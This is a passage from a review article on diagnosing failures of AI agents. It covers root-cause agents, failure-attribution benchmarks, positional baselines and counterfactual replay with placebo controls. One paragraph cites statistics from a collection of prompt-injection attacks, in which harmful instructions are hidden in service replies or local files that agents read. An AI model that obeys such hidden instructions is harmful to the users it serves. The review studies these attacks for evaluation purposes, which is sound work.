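| Commitment to one explanation | Early hypothesis kept | Finding not checked against other sources | Early hypothesis; few alternatives explored |

Wang, Liao and Wu (2026), in *STAR*, built automatic checks for much the same errors. This agreement means the patterns are probably real, although the evidence isn't fully independent. Kim's and Riddell's teams both used OpenRCA data, and all three teams used language models to help with labelling.

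### The model or the framework

Kim and colleagues attribute the most common errors to the framework because every model they tested misinterpreted data in at least 66% of runs, even though the models came from different companies and differed in ability. Their argument is weakened by testing only one framework, since the models might have made the same errors in any other.

Lu and colleagues ran six frameworks with two models each and measured how similar the mix of errors was in the failed runs, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The average similarity was 0.95 for the same framework with different models and 0.77 for different frameworks. The mix of errors varied more with the framework than with the model, at least for these two models. But Sonnet and Qwen made noticeably different errors within the same framework, so the model matters too.

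Errors remained widespread even in the simplified setting, which had no elaborate framework. Riddell and colleagues found that mistakes in reading metrics or choosing evidence were similarly common across models, but some models got stuck in repetition much more often than others. The models they tested had 3 to 104 billion parameters and are now well behind the best.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 90 cases from eight public datasets. They compared five published diagnostic agents with three simple setups that left the investigation to the model. In one of these setups, the model got a package of evidence and answered in a single call. The simple setups ranked a true root cause first in 65–77% of cases, averaged over three models, compared with 16–53% for the published agents. The researchers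 had to rebuild three of the five agents from their papers, which may have made those agents less accurate.

Fixed procedures can make an agent miss decisive evidence. In one case, a log showed that refused connections to the inventory service had risen from 43 to 609, and a model that received this line in its evidence package named the right service. FoA, one of the published agents, can only take the steps in its built-in procedures, so it never sees the logs if the procedure it follows has no step for reading them. A reader of its trajectory might attribute this to careless reasoning by the model, when the framework gave the model no way to read the logs.

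### Reading the patterns in a new case

Suppose an engineer at the shop reads the trajectory behind the agent's explanation and finds that the agent never compared the new version's queries with the old version's, never tested whether the new code caused the delay, and never considered another cause. These omissions are good reason to be suspicious, but a poor investigation can still find the right cause. The trajectory could have looked the same if the new version really had contained a slow query.

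Correct runs in Lu and colleagues' data also contain these errors. In the 684 runs without DiagGuard on the 57 cases, wrong runs averaged 3.29 kinds of error and correct runs averaged 0.71. The overall average was 1.94, so just under half of the runs must have been wrong. Since 57.3% of all runs left a claimed link untested, at least 60 runs must have done so and still named the right service.

The chance that a pattern indicates an error also depends on how often the agent is right. Suppose an agent is right in 80 of 100 runs, and a pattern appears in 60% of its wrong runs and 15% of its correct ones. The pattern would then appear in 12 wrong runs and 12 correct runs. Seeing it should raise the engineer's estimate of the chance of error from 20% to 50%, which is enough to justify another check but not to reject the answer.

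Some error patterns can be more common in correct runs. Riddell and colleagues found that accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower in runs with premature commitment, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence or failure to update. But runs labelled as having insufficient evidence were right more often than other runs. The researchers attribute this to requiring three hypotheses per run. A run counted as correct if any of the three was right and received the label if any was poorly supported, so a run whose first guess was right could still get the label because its third was weak.

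Some of the labels also depend on knowing the true cause. An engineer can check whether an agent compared the incident with a healthy period, or whether its proposed cause came before the effect, but she needs some idea of the true cause to tell whether the agent mistook a symptom for it. Researchers who know that a run failed may also look harder for errors in it, as Cook's point about hindsight suggests.

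Another advantage of benchmarks over real incidents is that the agent can usually reach the telemetry. In *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, Pinto (2026) followed Claude Code through eight database incidents at a company where he worked. Five of them depended on several processes using the database at once, and in all five the agent's first explanation was wrong. Its wrong explanations fitted everything it had seen up to then. It had no direct access to the live database, so a person had to run each query for it, and a brief lock might have disappeared before the query ran.

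Pinto found that missing access was the only problem in one of the five incidents, and that the other four also involved errors of reasoning. He was directing the agent and had no independent record of the true causes, so this division is partly his judgement. Still, before blaming an agent for not gathering evidence, a reviewer should find out whether the agent could have obtained it.

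## Labelled failures of AI agents

When an agent fails at its own task, the explanation usually names a step. For the film question described earlier, the explanation would be that an agent compared two rankings wrongly at step 16. Researchers score such explanations against the step labelled as decisive. Several studies from 2026 show that a method can often guess this label without working out what went wrong, in which case a high score means little.

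### Human labels in Who&When

The benchmark Who&When (2025) introduced this kind of test for teams of agents. According to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs by two systems that used GPT-4o. For each run, annotators marked the first decisive error and the agent responsible. Software assembled the team of agents in 126 runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from a single team designed by engineers and average about 52 steps. The best methods in the original study identified the labelled step in 25.5% of runs in the first group and 8.8% in the second.

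Newer models do better, but they still miss the labelled step in most runs. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the full transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the labelled step in 47% of the shorter runs and 28% of the longer ones. On failed coding runs that averaged 120 steps, no model got above 17.4%.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* blames the low scores largely on the benchmarks, which assume that each failure has one root cause. A count by Qi and colleagues supports this. They found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, but only one mistake per run is labelled. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and another 7% did no harm because nothing depended on them. The remaining 104, about two per run, persisted to the end. A judge model that names one of these gets no credit, even though the mistake is real.

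### One planted error per run

*Who&When Pro* (July 2026) replaces the annotators' judgement with planted errors. The researchers replay a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, add an error-producing instruction to the agent's prompt, and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs involving text, images and video, labelled with the agent, the step and the kind of error.

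Models score much higher on these runs. In *DeFA*'s tests on the text runs, three current models named the planted step in 68–72% of cases after reading the whole transcript, and the best method reached 80.3%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the runs with only one agent because it considers them nearly solved. But the three models *DeFA* tested named the right kind of error in only 26–28% of cases, so they are less reliable at identifying what went wrong than where it happened.

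Planted errors can also be easy to spot from wording alone. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and word fragments in them. It named the planted step in 90.9% of the text runs. It scored 82% on kinds of task that were missing from its training data, but only 49.0% on unfamiliar agent systems, where always naming the last step would have scored 49.4%. On natural failures from another benchmark, it scored 27.1%, even after training on that benchmark's labels. Much of what it learns seems to be how a planted error looks in a particular system's transcripts.

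Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found an extreme case in ALFAgent, a system that plays text games. In 310 of its 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning continues up to the planted error and then stops, because the steps after the run restarts contain none. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore locates the error 99.7% of the time, without any need to read the reasoning. The wording also reveals the error. A program that examined each step's reasoning separately found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95% of runs from another system whose reasoning usually continues to the end.

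Ordinary models don't seem to use the place where the reasoning stops. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored only 56–59% on ALFAgent, and when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Two small models that they had trained on the labels originally scored nearly 100%, so an engineer choosing a diagnostic tool by that score would have picked one of them, but they lost between 31 and 99 points when the reasoning was added.

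When a benchmark mixes planted and natural failures, the overall score can hide large differences between the two. On one such benchmark, AFTraj, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a program that reads only the words of the current turn. Both scored 50.3% overall, but the program scored 66% on planted errors to GPT-4.1's 48%, and 20% on natural ones to GPT-4.1's 55%. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. Still, the result on natural errors is probably the better guide for diagnosing real failures.

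### Always naming the last step

A method can also score well by exploiting where labels usually appear. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built SILENT-Bench from runs in which an agent handles airline or retail requests from a simulated customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the required state. In most failures, the agent stops too early, reports no error and ends politely.

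On three of the benchmark's five sets of runs, a rule that always names the last step matches the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. This is better than every model and method tested on those sets, although the rule doesn't depend on what happened in the run. Short runs raise its score. In the set where it scores 88%, 14 of the 34 runs have only one step, and choosing steps at random would match the label half the time across the set.

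Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting a method's positional lift:

Positional lift = (the method's accuracy) − (the accuracy of the best rule that looks only at position)

Each position rule always selects the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. The best rule is chosen on half of the runs, and its accuracy is measured on the other half. Lift is a method's accuracy minus that rule's accuracy, so a method with 70% accuracy has a lift of 50 points if the rule scores 20%, and −18 points if it scores 88%. A method's score is no evidence of skill if its lift is negative, but this doesn't prove that the method ignored the run.

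To find out why the last step does so well, they checked whether each failed run had a step that made failure unavoidable. They took the database as it stood after each step and tried to complete the task from there with the correct actions. If this worked before a step but not after it, that step was decisive. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step.

The other 530 were omissions. The agent did nothing irreversible, so the task could still have been completed when it stopped, and no single step made the failure unavoidable. By convention, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, either by handing the customer to a human or by using a tool for the last time. That point is nearly always at the end, so the last-step rule succeeds mostly because of how they assigned the labels, as they acknowledge. On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best position-based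 rule scored 44%, about the same as the 42% expected from guessing.

The share of failures with a verified step varies widely. It was 36% for airline requests and 2% for retail requests with the same agent, and 87% for telecom requests with a different one. The share also depends on how the step is verified. For a coding agent, it was 7.6% when the researchers checked whether the official repair would still make the program pass its tests, and 52.4% when they checked only whether the repair could still be inserted into the code.

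### Methods that beat the position rules

Who&When is less vulnerable to this shortcut because its labels are more spread out. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the shorter runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the longer ones. Naagarajan and Streif compared these figures with published results for methods including *AgenTracer*, which trains a small model on failures labelled by replay and fault injection, and CHIEF, which turns the transcript into a graph of dependencies (Wang, Wu and colleagues, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, 2026). RAFFLES and CORRECT are other methods for finding the decisive step.

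| Method | Shorter runs | Clearly beats position | Longer runs | Clearly beats position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% | | 12.1% | |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% | Yes | 27.6% | Yes |
| CHIEF | Not compared | | 29.3% | Yes |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | Yes | 20.7% | No |
| CORRECT | 38.1% | Yes | 17.2% | No |

The original study's best results don't clearly beat rules based only on a step's position on either part of the data, and on the longer runs they fall below the last-step rule. A slightly better rule, always naming the second step, scores 26% on the shorter runs. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT also score well above that.

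The advantages on the longer runs are much less certain. CHIEF's 29.3% is 17 correct answers out of 58, compared with seven for the last-step rule. When Qi and colleagues ran CHIEF themselves, it scored 19.0%, or 11 correct. CHIEF also had the lowest average across several benchmarks of the 11 methods they compared, below all seven models that simply read the transcript.

None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agents' transcripts clearly beat rules based only on a step's position, after they corrected for the number of comparisons. An advantage can survive this correction, since some models did beat position rules on written solutions to maths problems, where the label marks the first wrong step. Those models were right 32–52% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best position rules.

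### Three decisive steps in one run

Some wrong answers occur because the judge model and the labels use different definitions of the decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif asked a judge model, Mistral-Small-24B, to identify the decisive step in two sets of airline runs, and it tended to name an early mistake. When they told it that the decisive step for an omission is where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on the other, and none of its previously correct answers became wrong.

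The new instruction describes where most of the labels are, so this improvement doesn't mean that the judge became better at diagnosis. The original 41% may not reflect much diagnosis either, because 14 of the 34 runs in that set have only one step, and naming that step in each would give 41%. Even with the instruction, the judge scored below the last-step rule on both sets.

The definitions can differ widely, as an invented run illustrates. A customer asks an agent to move a Thursday flight to Friday, but only if the change is free.

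1. The agent looks up the booking.
2. It searches for Saturday flights by mistake.
3. It notices the wrong day and searches for Friday flights.
4. It reads the fare rules, which list a $90 fee, but notes that the change is free.
5. It tells the customer that the change is free, and the customer agrees.
6. It changes the ticket, and the airline charges a $90 fee that it never refunds.
7. It confirms the new flight.

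The agent made its first error at step 2 but fixed it immediately, so correcting that error would not have prevented the failure. The false note at step 4 is the earliest error whose correction would have prevented it, assuming the agent would have acted on the corrected note. Step 6 is the point of no return, because until then the agent could have reread the rules and stopped.

Researchers use all three definitions. The maths benchmark labels the first wrong step. Wang, Wu and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction turns failure into success. *CoEvo-RSI* defines the decisive step as the one at which failure becomes unrecoverable, but it tests its models on Who&When Pro, whose labels mark where somebody planted the error. A judge that named step 4 of the flight run would be wrong under two of the three definitions. Step 4 is probably the most useful answer for someone improving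 how the agent reads fare rules, but a team adding a confirmation before irreversible actions needs to know about step 6.

The second definition also depends on which agent is assumed to finish the run after the correction. Qi and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run "unfold correctly", would have led to success. Taken literally, this makes step 2 decisive, because an agent that searched for the right day and then did everything else correctly would have succeeded. Their annotators avoided this result by excluding mistakes that the agent later repaired. If the original agent finishes the run, with the same tendency to misread fare rules, the run still fails after step 2 is corrected.

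### Imagining the corrected run

CHIEF estimates what would have happened after the correction without the expense of replaying the run. A language model divides the transcript into subtasks and writes down what each should have achieved. It then works backwards from the subtasks that fell short to the steps that may have caused the problem, and dismisses an error if later steps show that the agent recovered. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this counterfactual attribution.

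The transcript can show that an agent recovered from a mistake, as at step 3 of the flight run, but not what the agent would have done after writing a correct note at step 4. The agent might have declined the change, found another fare, or changed the ticket anyway, and the airline's system might have responded in ways that appear nowhere in the record. A model that predicts how the corrected run would have gone has to guess all of this, and the transcript can't reveal whether the guesses are wrong.

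Transcripts may also omit part of what happened. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined cases in which software between the model and a tool changed a command before the tool received it. The transcript doesn't show the command the tool received. A judge model that read the transcripts attributed 97 of 102 failures to the language model.

Running the counterfactual means restoring the run at step 4, replacing the note and letting the agent continue. This produces an observation instead of a prediction, but a repeated run can also succeed by chance, so the test needs a control. *ReplayRCA* (2026) adds that a change which makes a failed run succeed is not necessarily at the earliest cause of the failure.

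Reading the transcript can still reduce the number of steps worth replaying. On the shorter Who&When runs, the word-based program by Duan and colleagues ranked the labelled step first in 37% of cases and among the top three in 78%. Random selection would place it among the top three in 35%.

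## Replay experiments

Suppose a judge model reads the failed flight change and answers that the decisive error was at step 4, where the agent noted that a change with a $90 fee was free. Counterfactual replay tests this answer by running a corrected version:

1. The tester restores everything as it was just before step 4, including the airline's database and the agent's conversation so far.
2. She replaces the original action. Here the new note would say that the change costs $90.
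3. The same agent continues on its own and produces every later step afresh.
4. She repeats the continuation several times, because a language model may act differently each time, and counts the successes.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids these continuations, as CHIEF does. It has a language model write a corrected transcript, join the opening of that transcript to the original later steps and estimate the outcome. In the flight example, the agent in the combined transcript would note the $90 fee at step 4 but still tell the customer at step 5 that the change was free.

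Even if four of five real continuations succeed, the agent might have done nearly as well without the correction, for example by rereading the fare rules before it changed the ticket. A placebo replay measures how often the agent succeeds without the correction. The tester restores the same state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue the same number of times. If three of those five runs also succeed, the corrected note added only one success in five runs, which could easily be luck.

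### How ReplayRCA scores a diagnosis

*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark from October 2026, scores diagnoses in this way. Its agents are small language models that do back-office work for a simulated online shop. One kind of task is to work out what a customer is owed for late deliveries. The traps include an outdated policy, another customer with the same name, and a memo that changes the promised dates but has a dull title. Software checks every refund to the cent and every required email, so the benchmark needs no judge model.

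A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole failed run. It learns that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement action. The researchers call its score causal repair:

Causal repair = (success rate after the replacement) − (success rate of the placebo)

Each rate comes from five continuations, and the score is in percentage points. Software restores a run by repeating the recorded actions from the beginning and confirming that every tool result matches the record exactly. The researchers do not let the diagnoser send advice to the agent. They discard or shorten free text in the replacement action, since a diagnoser could otherwise write the full solution into the "reason" field of a refund.

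The study included only failures that recurred. A failure qualified if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays starting from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

### Two changes one step apart

In one of these runs, the agent issued a series of refunds, the last of them €2.66 at step 42. It emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checker's only complaint was a missing or incomplete email. The 13 diagnosers proposed these changes:

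| Change | Success after the change | Placebo at the same step | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: a new email (seven models) | 5/5 | 1/5 | +80 |
| Step 43: a new email (two models) | 4/5 | 1/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up an order (two models) | 3/5 | 0/5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order (one model) | 1/5 | 0/5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (one model) | 0/5 | 3/5 | −60 |

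The model that chose step 42 was one step away from the popular answer, but it seems to have replaced a correct refund with a wrong one. The checker had found nothing wrong with the refunds. The placebo runs kept the €2.66, and the agent succeeded in three of the five.

That placebo also serves as a control for the email, because it repeats the refund at step 42 and then lets the agent write the email again. The agent succeeded three times in five. The placebo at step 43 repeats the faulty email, and the agent recovered only once in five. The best replacement emails therefore gained 80 percentage points over repeating the faulty email, but only 40 over letting the agent try again. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different effects, so a replay result means little unless the tester says which control she used.

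Five continuations is also a small sample. If changing the refund had no effect, all three successes in the ten runs would still have come from the placebo runs about one time in 12. The result for the email is firmer, because 43 of the 45 continuations with a new email succeeded.

### Thirteen models compared

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score over the 62 failures, at +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between the 13 models remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Haiku scored +47.4 at its highest setting, which would have put it fourth. The order of the models therefore means little, but all 13 could often find a single action that rescued a run.

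The researchers also replayed the agent's own action at a random step, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo for comparison, a diagnoser that picked random steps and changed nothing would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

Real diagnoses benefited much less from such recoveries, with each model's final score only 2 to 12 points below its raw success rate. This is probably because a random step often comes before the mistake and gives the agent another chance to avoid it, while diagnosers tend to pick the mistake itself. The correction still changes some comparisons. GPT-6 Luna had a higher raw success rate than Claude Opus 5.5 (48.7% vs. 45.5%) but a lower score (+37.1 vs. +42.9).

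Scoring the models by agreement would have ranked them differently. In place of a label for each failure, the researchers used the step that most of the other models had chosen. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this consensus most often, in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth at repairing runs. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between agreeing with the consensus and repairing the run was only 0.43. This estimate is rough because there are so few models, but some gap is expected, since a model can pick the right step and still propose a useless action there.

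Choosing the last step every time does well on some labelled benchmarks, but here it lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 17 points. A model that is good at explaining failures is also not necessarily as good at preventing them. The same model scored +45.2 after the runs had finished but only +30.6 when it had to intervene while they were under way.

These averages are a weak guide for an engineer with a single incident. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them, and its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. She would learn more by replaying the diagnosis she has been given.

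### Letting the agent choose again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replays a failed run from a chosen step without supplying a corrected action. It keeps the earlier steps unchanged, lets the same agent choose its action again, and runs the rest forward many times. If the failure becomes much rarer, the outcome was sensitive to that choice. Shah treats the run as a structural causal model in which the agent is one of the mechanisms, and reports every effect with a confidence interval.

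Choosing again at one step also changes everything after it. In the flight run, an agent that goes back to step 2 gets a new chance to read the fare rules correctly at step 4, so step 2 would seem to matter even though the agent had already fixed its mistake there. To avoid this, Shah selects the latest step where choosing again still has a clear effect, and calls it the point of commitment. In the flight run, this would be step 6 if the agent sometimes rechecks the fee before changing the ticket, and an earlier step if it never does.

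The method can miss an error that the agent makes every time. If the agent always misreads this kind of fare rule, it will write the same false note whenever it repeats step 4, so the replay will show no effect from that step. Replacing the note with a correct one would reveal the error.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. In the recorded run, both went wrong. The chance of failure is then:

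- 9% if the agent chooses again at both steps (0.3 × 0.3);
- 30% if one step stays as it was and the agent chooses again at the other;
- 100% if both steps stay as they were.

Testing one step at a time counts part of the effect twice. Shah divides the effect between the steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Keeping one bad step adds 21 points when the other is not kept (from 9% to 30%) and 70 points when it is (from 30% to 100%). Each step is therefore assigned the average, 45.5 points, and the two add up to the full rise of 91 points. In Shah's simulation of this case, the method gave estimates of 44 and 45 points.

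That simulation is also the main evidence for the method. Shah tested it on two small artificial models with known causes, but does not report how accurate the method is on real agents' failures.

### Other replay methods and their controls

*AgenTracer* labels the failures it trains on by replacing an agent's action with a correct one and continuing the run to find the decisive error. Label quality depends on where the correct action comes from, because a replacement that contains the answer could make a failed run succeed when inserted at almost any step.

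Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned to replay in *DoVer* after reviewing 29 labelled runs from Who&When and finding the label uncertain in 14. One reason for the uncertainty was that an agent often makes several attempts within one run, each with its own plan and mistakes. In their method, a model proposes an error in each attempt. The method then rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point and continues the run three times.

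A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents mostly carried out the change but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to open it again did not help.

In 234 attempts on three sets of research and web tasks, DoVer validated 49 diagnoses, refuted 46 and partly validated 16. The other 123 attempts were inconclusive, often because the agents could not do what the new instruction required. For example, the browsing agent was told to jump to the end of an article but could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave the agent the missing command and better handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the inconclusive cases.

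DoVer has no placebo. If its agents recovered from a random step as often as those in ReplayRCA, about 19% of pointless changes would still succeed in at least two of three runs, close to the 21% of diagnoses that DoVer validated. The agents and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that the validated diagnoses passed by chance, but three placebo runs per attempt would have helped to rule that out.

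*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses replay results to improve the diagnosis itself. The method identifies a suspected step, tries a correction based on that diagnosis, and uses a change from failure to success as evidence when choosing its final answer. Lin and colleagues report that it located errors more accurately on four benchmarks than the other methods using the same diagnosing model.

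Lin and colleagues' study also has better controls than most. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) report in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that it included both placebo and wrong-step replays. Wrong-step replays are useful because if a correction works equally well at another step, its success is poor evidence about where the error was. But the controls ran the model at a slightly more random setting than the main replays, so the comparison isn't exact.

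*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each step in three ways and holds the step responsible if any version makes the run succeed. This rule assigns responsibility too readily when an agent sometimes recovers by itself. If each continuation had a 27.7% chance of success, a step would have a 62% chance of being held responsible even if the rewrites had no effect.

CausalFlow also doesn't always run the continuation. It re-executed the corrected run only for programming tasks, where it could run the code, and predicted the outcome for maths problems, web questions and medical browsing. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but 354 of those repairs were predicted.

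| Method | What it changes | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Puts a correct action in place of the agent's | The original failure |
| DoVer | Rewrites a plan or an instruction | The original failure, using three continuations |
| REFLECT | Adds a correction to the conversation | Placebo and wrong-step replays |
| CausalFlow | Rewrites a step in three ways | The original failure; the new outcome is often a prediction |
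| Causal Agent Replay | Lets the agent choose its action again | The original outcome, with a confidence interval |
| ReplayRCA | Replaces one action | A placebo at the same step, with five continuations each |

### Whether the replay reproduces the event

A replay can explain the original failure only if the restored run behaves like the original. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks and measured how often the same failure returned. When they restarted each task from the beginning, the same failure occurred in 68% of attempts. When they instead fed the agents the recorded model and tool replies up to the step where an annotator had located the failure, then let the run continue live, it occurred in 81%.

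Changes outside the agent account for some of the rest. For example, Wikipedia answered an agent's request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests. The agents' behavior also varied, even though Luan and colleagues used the model's least random setting. In one case, three replays of the same opening ended in three different unsupported answers.

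Successful runs were just as unstable. Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. An engineer who saw only one of those failures might look for a cause in whatever had changed since the successful run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (November 2026) show that a restored state can differ from the original even when it passes a strict check. In their test environment, tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. They took snapshots at 24 points and restored five copies of each. They checked the copies by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the stored data that almost never match unless the data are identical. A fixed script then continued each run, so no language model could add variation.

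The hashes matched, and the five copies behaved identically in all 24 cases. But the restored runs differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

The snapshot did not record the position in the sequence of random numbers that the environment used to determine which tool calls would fail. A program usually generates such numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. The live run had already used some of the numbers by the time of the snapshot, but each restored copy started the sequence from the beginning. The copies therefore matched one another but not the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 cases matched the live run at both failure rates.

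The differences never changed the final result, because the script retried every failed call until it worked. A tester who compared only outcomes would not have noticed them. Because of the retries, the experiment also doesn't show how much such errors distort real diagnoses. A language model might respond to an unexpected tool failure by trying a different approach, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

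A placebo replay would not reliably reveal that the restored state is incomplete, because the placebo and the changed run both start from that state and lack the same things. The difference between their outcomes can accurately measure the change's effect in the replay and still misstate the effect it would have had in the original event.

### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that testers measure this and publish the result as a replay certificate. The tester restores a state, changes nothing, continues with a fixed script and compares the result with an uninterrupted run. The certificate reports how often the two agree, and she decides beforehand how much agreement she needs. Comparing restored copies only with one another isn't enough, as the 24 snapshots show.

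How closely restored runs must match live ones depends on the claim. The tester needs an exact match, including every random event, to say that a particular run would have succeeded. If she claims only that a correction raises the success rate, the restored and live runs need only have similar rates, within a margin chosen in advance and over enough repetitions.

Exact matches may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one such model, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched. All 34 calls matched on a system they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah also notes that hosted models vary even at their least random setting, because the servers process requests in changing groups, which slightly changes the results of the arithmetic.

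According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay all lack a measured certificate. ReplayRCA has part of one, since it checks that every tool result up to the chosen step matches the record. Its simulated shop has no randomness, so the remaining variation comes from the agent. This is good support for claims about success rates, and ReplayRCA's score measures only those rates.

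The check matters because restoration can fail silently. In another environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied a saved database file back into place, but this had no effect because the program was still using a version in memory. No error appeared, and they noticed only because they had compared the restored state with the saved one.

### Causes and companions of failure

The case for replay is that reading transcripts can leave the cause of a failure unclear. Hard tasks produce long histories, more errors and more failures, so a reviewer who finds many earlier errors in failed runs can't tell whether those errors caused the failures or the difficulty of the tasks caused both. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that no label assigned by reading a finished transcript, however carefully, can separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

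Their own data include an example, from a collection of attacks on agents in which someone hides harmful instructions in material the agent will read. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% had arrived in replies from online services, and the rest in local files and similar places. The people who built the collection had put the attack in a service reply in 84.6% of all the tasks, so the 84.9% figure doesn't show that service replies are the most dangerous route. After adjustment for the type of attack and of harmful behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference.

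To test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would hold the restored world fixed and change only the history the agent sees. They describe four kinds of change:

- correct the earlier errors;
- keep the text but attribute it to someone else, such as a user instead of the agent;
- replace the history with harmless text of the same length;
- insert an error that never happened.

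Comparing the corrected history with harmless text of equal length helps separate the effect of the errors from that of a long conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have designed a larger experiment of this kind but have not run it.

They would accept labels from a method that reads transcripts if its developers had checked it against replays on a representative set of failures and reported how often it was right. This seems reasonable, since few teams would have the resources to replay every failure.

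### When a rescued run misleads

*ReplayRCA* describes an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A diagnoser can repair the run at step 5 by making the agent read the policy, or at step 40 by entering the right amount. Either repair earns full credit if it works, but only the one at step 5 addresses why the amount was wrong.

The second kind of repair can also succeed because the diagnoser has done part of the task itself. In the email example, Grok 4.7's replacement had the amount €259.40 in the subject line. A diagnoser that can work out what the email should contain can fix the run without knowing why the agent got it wrong. When diagnosers chose the final step of a run by their own judgement, 90% of the continuations succeeded. The researchers note that many of these failed runs were missing just one action at the end, so they were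 easy to repair whatever caused the omission.

A run can succeed while the fault remains. Luan and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In a fresh run they still lacked the records, but they used general knowledge of the city's weather to give an answer of 30%, which the checker accepted. If someone had changed a suspected cause before that run, the success would have falsely confirmed their explanation.

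If a correction doesn't rescue a run, the result is equally hard to interpret. Five of ReplayRCA's 62 failures went unrepaired by all 13 models, perhaps because one action was not enough to fix them. Failures with three or more kinds of violation had an average repair score of 13 points, compared with 74 for those missing just an email and a refund. A run with two independent mistakes will still fail if only one is corrected, as with the two jobs that could each saturate the disk.

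Correcting only the history creates a different problem when the mistake has already changed the world. Suppose a tester restores the flight run after step 6, when the airline has charged the $90, and corrects the note from step 4. The agent then reads that it knew about the fee and changed the ticket anyway. An agent that had read the rules properly would probably never have reached this situation, so the replayed agent's behaviour is poor evidence of the effect a correct note would have had. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the run to a point before the mistake, or correcting the world along with the history.

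Replay works best on failures that happen nearly every time. ReplayRCA looked for failures in a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed about 92% of the tasks, and found three that recurred in 210 attempts. In placebo replays of those three, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. When the placebo success rate is 80%, a correction can raise it by at most 20 percentage points, and five continuations are too few to detect that reliably. As agents improve, more of the failures that engineers want explained will probably be occasional ones like these.

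### Cost and access

Testing every step of a 66-step run takes 660 continuations if each step gets one replacement, with five continuations and five placebo continuations. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by running the same model on the same task until it succeeds, comparing the successful run with the failed one, and replaying only the steps where they diverge. This can't help when the model never succeeds. The search also works backwards from the answer and stops at the first repair that works, so it can pick a later step than the root cause, which the paper defines as the earliest repairable step.

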